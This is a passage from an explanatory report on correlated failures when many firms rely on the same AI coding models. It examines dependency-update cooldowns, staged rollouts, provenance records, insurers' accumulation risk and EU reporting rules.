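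Two vendors' tools may run the same model, or models trained on much of the same code. A firm can check whether the tools fail on the same tasks by giving both of them tasks that it has already solved. Suppose each fails 20 of 200 tasks. If their failures were independent, they would have about two in common (20 × 20 / 200). If they have 12 in common, the second tool succeeds on only eight of the 20 tasks that the first one fails.

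A firm that pays for a second model to review the first one's work should choose a capable reviewer, because in the review experiments the reviewer's ability mattered at least as much as its difference from the first model.

### Staged rollouts and smaller campaigns

A staged rollout releases a change to a small share of a firm's systems and extends it to more of them only if the first ones keep working normally. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a new defect breaks one request in 10,000. If 1% of the traffic goes to the new version, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure on the first day and a 95% chance by the end of the third. A full release would break about 100 requests on the first day. But with a staged rollout, the firm has to run two versions side by side while it waits for results, and someone has to notice a single failed request.

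A staged rollout exposes a defect only if the trigger is present during the rollout. The Windows defect behind Microsoft's email outage ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, so a rollout lasting several weeks would probably not have exposed it. Similarly, a login page with a sample key appears to work normally at every stage until an attacker tries the key. When a rollout does expose a defect, it protects only the firm running it unless that firm tells others.

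People who run agents across many repositories can use the same approach. In the earlier example, 210 of 300 projects merged a flawed encryption change. If the operator had first sent it to ten projects and read the replies, there would have been a 97% chance that at least one reviewer noticed the flaw. On average, about 13 projects would have merged the change, counting the 3% of cases in which nobody noticed the flaw and the operator sent the change to the remaining projects.

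An operator in a hurry might not wait, and a project can't make them wait. A project can limit each contributor to, say, three open pull requests, but that wouldn't stop a campaign that sends one change to each project. A hosting site such as GitHub could limit how many repositories one account can contact in a day. That would slow a campaign, but it wouldn't affect 300 developers whose agents separately make the same mistake.

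### Waiting before installing a new release

A cooldown keeps a tool from installing a package version until that version has been public for a set time. In September 2025, an attacker stole an npm maintainer's login details and published harmful versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the harmful versions were available for about two hours. An update bot with no cooldown could have proposed them in that time, but a one-day cooldown would have prevented this. Dependabot now waits at least three days by default before it proposes an ordinary update.

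The evidence for short waits before installing new releases is fairly strong. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish 41 harmful releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. The five that a one-day wait would have missed came from two attacks, so it would have kept out every harmful release from the other ten.

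The sample includes only attacks that were found and documented, so it probably leaves out some that take the longest to detect. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant or sabotage by a package's own maintainer. If waiting becomes standard, attackers have more reason to hide their code for longer.

Since version 11, the npm installer pnpm has by default installed only releases that are at least a day old, unless none of them fits the request. A package that an attacker registered this morning under an invented name has no release that old, so the default setting would let it through. A strict one-day wait would block it for a day, but neither setting would help if the attacker had registered the name a month ago.

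Coverage is also uneven. Andrew Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) lists support for waits in all the main JavaScript and Python installers, but none yet in Go's tools or in Composer, PHP's package manager. A wait that a project sets in its own files may not apply when a developer or agent installs something outside the project.

Few projects had chosen to delay dependency updates before a delay became the default. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular projects between July 2025 and April 2026. Most that set a general delay chose seven days, perhaps partly because zizmor, a security checker, flags anything shorter by default. Warnings from such checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security.

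If most projects wait the same length of time before installing a new release, their installations happen later but nearly as close together. With a seven-day wait, for example, many projects may install the release on the eighth day if nobody has found a fault by then. Random waits of between three and 14 days would spread the installations out, so some projects would be warned of a fault after it had affected those that installed first.

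### Who finds the problem if everyone waits

Delaying dependency updates, like delaying new releases of a coding tool, works only if someone else finds the fault first. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson argues that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers, and that this can't be a sensible rule for a whole community.

*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a reply from William Woodruff, an early advocate of waiting before installing new releases. Woodruff says that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly, and that some people will always install new releases immediately.

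Whether waiting to install new releases protects firms depends on how faults are found. Suppose a thousand firms each wait a day, and a security company that scans every new release finds a harmful one after five hours. None of the firms will install it. But if a fault is found only when it harms someone, and all thousand firms wait seven days, nobody learns anything in that time and they may all install the release together.

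Woodruff's reply is convincing for stolen accounts, because security companies scan for malicious code. It is weaker for ordinary mistakes, such as a change that corrupts data under heavy load, because usually no one finds those until users run into them. It does not apply to code that a model writes for one firm, since no one outside the firm can test it. Waiting a week to release a generated login page helps only if someone at the firm checks it during that week.

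Paterson would rather have registries hold every new release for a few days before making it available. Scanners and volunteers could examine it in the meantime, and the maintainers would get a notice that might alert them to a stolen account. Debian already does something similar, holding packages for two to ten days before they move to its testing version. A central queue would also protect people and agents that had never set up a waiting period of their own.

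Readers of Brockmeier's article point out that maintainers need a way to skip the queue for urgent security fixes. An attacker with a maintainer's account might be able to skip it too. Woodruff also thinks a queue would be better, but says that instant publication is hard to take away now that developers expect it.

### When the delayed release is a security fix

Dependabot exempts security fixes from the wait, but it treats a release as a security fix only after someone has published an advisory about the flaw. If the fix comes out before the advisory, Dependabot holds it back like an ordinary update. Attackers can meanwhile compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and one of Brockmeier's readers says language models have made this much easier.

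Attackers sometimes exploit flaws before any update policy can help. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, attackers were already exploiting 23.43% of the flaws on one list of exploited vulnerabilities when those flaws became public. The median time from publication to listing was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a much shorter median for the US government's list, down from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. The two companies track different lists, and the date of listing may be later than the first attack, so neither median shows how long a firm can safely wait. Rapid7 also found confirmed exploitation of only 0.8% of disclosures. Delaying most fixes therefore does no harm, but a firm can't always tell in advance which ones are urgent.

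For a rough estimate of when waiting is worthwhile, suppose that each year a firm would otherwise install one malicious release, and that two of its security fixes come out before any advisory. A three-day wait prevents one break-in but adds six days of exposure to known flaws. It prevents more break-ins than it causes unless attackers have more than a one-in-six chance per day of getting in through an unfixed flaw. Few flaws are likely to be that dangerous, but one like PHP2Shell could be, so a firm needs a way to skip the wait manually.

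A three-day wait is also short compared with how long many projects already take to adopt fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Java packages from the Maven registry, reports a median delay of 88.1 days among projects that adopted a fix after the flaw became public. Three more days would lengthen that by about 3%. Projects that had set up Dependabot's ordinary updates tended to adopt fixes sooner, though better-maintained projects may also be more likely to set it up. For a slow project, automatic updates with a short wait would probably be an improvement on both counts.

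Rules based on a release's origin involve the same conflict. An optional pnpm rule blocks any version that has weaker evidence of who published it than an earlier version had. A release uploaded with a stolen password often lacks the signed record that a project's automated build would leave. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstructions, the rule caught 17 of the 41 harmful releases, including all five that a one-day wait would have missed. But the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding evidence.

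The rule also blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of them were blocked because of a single security fix to the package semver. A maintainer had published the fix by hand for people still using an older version, and pnpm treated it as a possible takeover. Nearly a thousand public projects that use the rule now make an exception for that release.

### Records of which model wrote a change

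Provenance records can shorten the search for a faulty model's mistakes. In the earlier example, a month-long fault raised the share of changes missing a permission check from 1% to 3%, and each firm accepted ten relevant changes a month. A firm that learned of the fault after a year would have about 120 changes to read. If it knew the dates of the fault, it could read only the ten from that month. If its records also showed that the faulty model wrote four of those, it could start with them. At half an hour per change, reading those four would take two hours, compared with 60 hours for all 120.

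Most firms don't keep records of how their AI-generated code was produced. The usual trace is a co-author line. Unlike several rivals, Claude Code adds this line to its commits by default, and in many public commits it also names the model. A pull request from Copilot's account shows which tool was used, but not which of its dozens of models wrote the code. Even a model's name doesn't show the tool's version, the reasoning effort or the state of the provider's servers, each of which caused some of the faults that Anthropic has described.

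No one appears to have published a count of how often this line survives a merge. Many projects combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, and the maintainer can rewrite the commit message. If someone later reformats the code, a search for who last changed a line of code will lead to the reformatting instead of the original commit. Code that a developer pastes from a chat window usually has no record of its origin.

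Incomplete records can give firms false reassurance. If records survive for 60% of the affected changes, a search by model finds about 120 of the 200 flaws that the month-long fault added. The firms may believe they have finished while about 80 flaws remain.

Package registries already keep more reliable records for some software. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, 43% of npm packages had at least one release with signed provenance, which identifies the repository and the automated process that built the release, but not who or what wrote the code. Adding the model and tool to a signed record of each commit seems feasible, but coding tools would have to supply the information, and projects would have to keep it through every merge.

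### Rollback and notices from providers

Rolling back, or restoring the previous version, is the quickest repair for a change that has just gone live. It becomes harder with time, as other code comes to depend on the change. Using it to respond to a faulty model would also remove changes that don't have the defect. In the example, undoing everything the thousand firms accepted that month would remove 10,000 changes, of which only 300 have a missing check. A rollback also can't recover data that an attacker has already copied.

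A notice from the provider would let firms narrow their search. Anthropic's accounts of its faults help by giving dates, products and model names. But Anthropic published them after it had corrected the faults, and they do not describe the mistakes customers should look for in code they had already accepted. A more useful notice would describe the defect and, if possible, include a scanner rule that finds it.

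Publishing such a notice also carries a risk. If a provider announced that its model often writes a certain secret key, attackers could try the key before customers had replaced it. The provider could first warn affected customers privately. It may be the only party able to identify them, by searching the model's stored answers for the exact key, if it still has those answers and its privacy rules allow the search.

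For ordinary defects, the provider would first have to notice the pattern. That could take longer than the weeks Anthropic needed to confirm its server faults, because nobody complains about a missing permission check until someone exploits it.

### How insurers treat losses that come together

Correlated failures matter directly to insurers, who normally rely on only a few customers having a loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers the thousand firms and pays $1 million for each failure, or $10 million in an average year. If the failures are independent, the insurer will pay more than about $18 million in only one year out of a hundred. If all the firms share a model with a 10% chance of the bad habit, that threshold rises to about $112 million. The insurer would need far more money in reserve to sell the same cover.

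Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one failure causes many losses at once. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not the many simultaneous losses that a failure in a shared model or supplier would cause. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a similar warning from Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers and considers such losses hard to model with existing methods.

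Insurers usually limit correlated losses by spreading policies across regions and industries, but a bank in Spain and a shop in Canada may use the same coding model. A report quoted by Asia Insurance Review says this is not enough when customers run nearly identical systems, and advises insurers to check which models their customers share.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Their definition of generative AI covers systems that create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. S&P Global reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI. AIG said it had no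 immediate plans to use its exclusions.

It is too early to tell how much cover firms will lose. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were filing more exclusions, but that it might not be clear how widely insurers would apply them until policies came up for renewal. Verisk's forms are for general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and damage to other people's property. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) says that cyber or property insurance may still pay when an AI failure interrupts a business. For a firm whose website fails, the wording of its cyber policy may therefore matter more than the new forms.

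Insurers have few past losses from which to set prices. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes AI-related losses as lagging behind the risk, and AI as often an aggravating factor rather than the direct cause. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* gives a figure of $100 billion for a severe AI event, but this comes from a scenario that is explicitly not a forecast. The figure also covers AI failures in general, so it is little help in estimating the size of a loss from shared defects in code.

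An exclusion protects the insurer but does not reduce the thousand firms' losses. The insurer could instead limit the total it pays for any one common cause. It would then have to show that the failures had the same cause, which would be difficult without records of which model wrote the code. Insurers receive claims from many firms, so if they asked each one which model and tool had written the faulty code, they might notice a pattern that no single firm could see.

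### What the law requires companies to report

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products sold in the EU to report flaws in those products that attackers are exploiting. The maker must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform its users.

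These duties apply to one product at a time. If 40 companies sold apps with the same missing check and attackers exploited all of them, the authorities could receive 40 separate reports. The Act does not require companies to say whether a coding model wrote the code, so someone at an agency would have to recognize the pattern. A company does not have to report a defect that nobody has exploited, even if it suspects that other companies' products have the same one.

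The Act would not cover many of the thousand login pages, because it applies to products that companies put on the market, not to a firm's ordinary website. The Act also requires a maker that finds a flaw in a component to tell whoever maintains that component. A coding model isn't a component of the program it writes, so the Act does not seem to require the maker to tell the model's provider.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering the provider. It requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but defines these by their consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A model's tendency to write the same key would not count until it had led to such harm.

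No current rule appears to require anyone to report a defect pattern that a model repeats in separate organizations' code. Vulnerability catalogues have a similar gap, because an entry normally names a product. The entry for Lovable describes a flaw in many separately owned websites, but Lovable could be listed as the product because it had generated them all.
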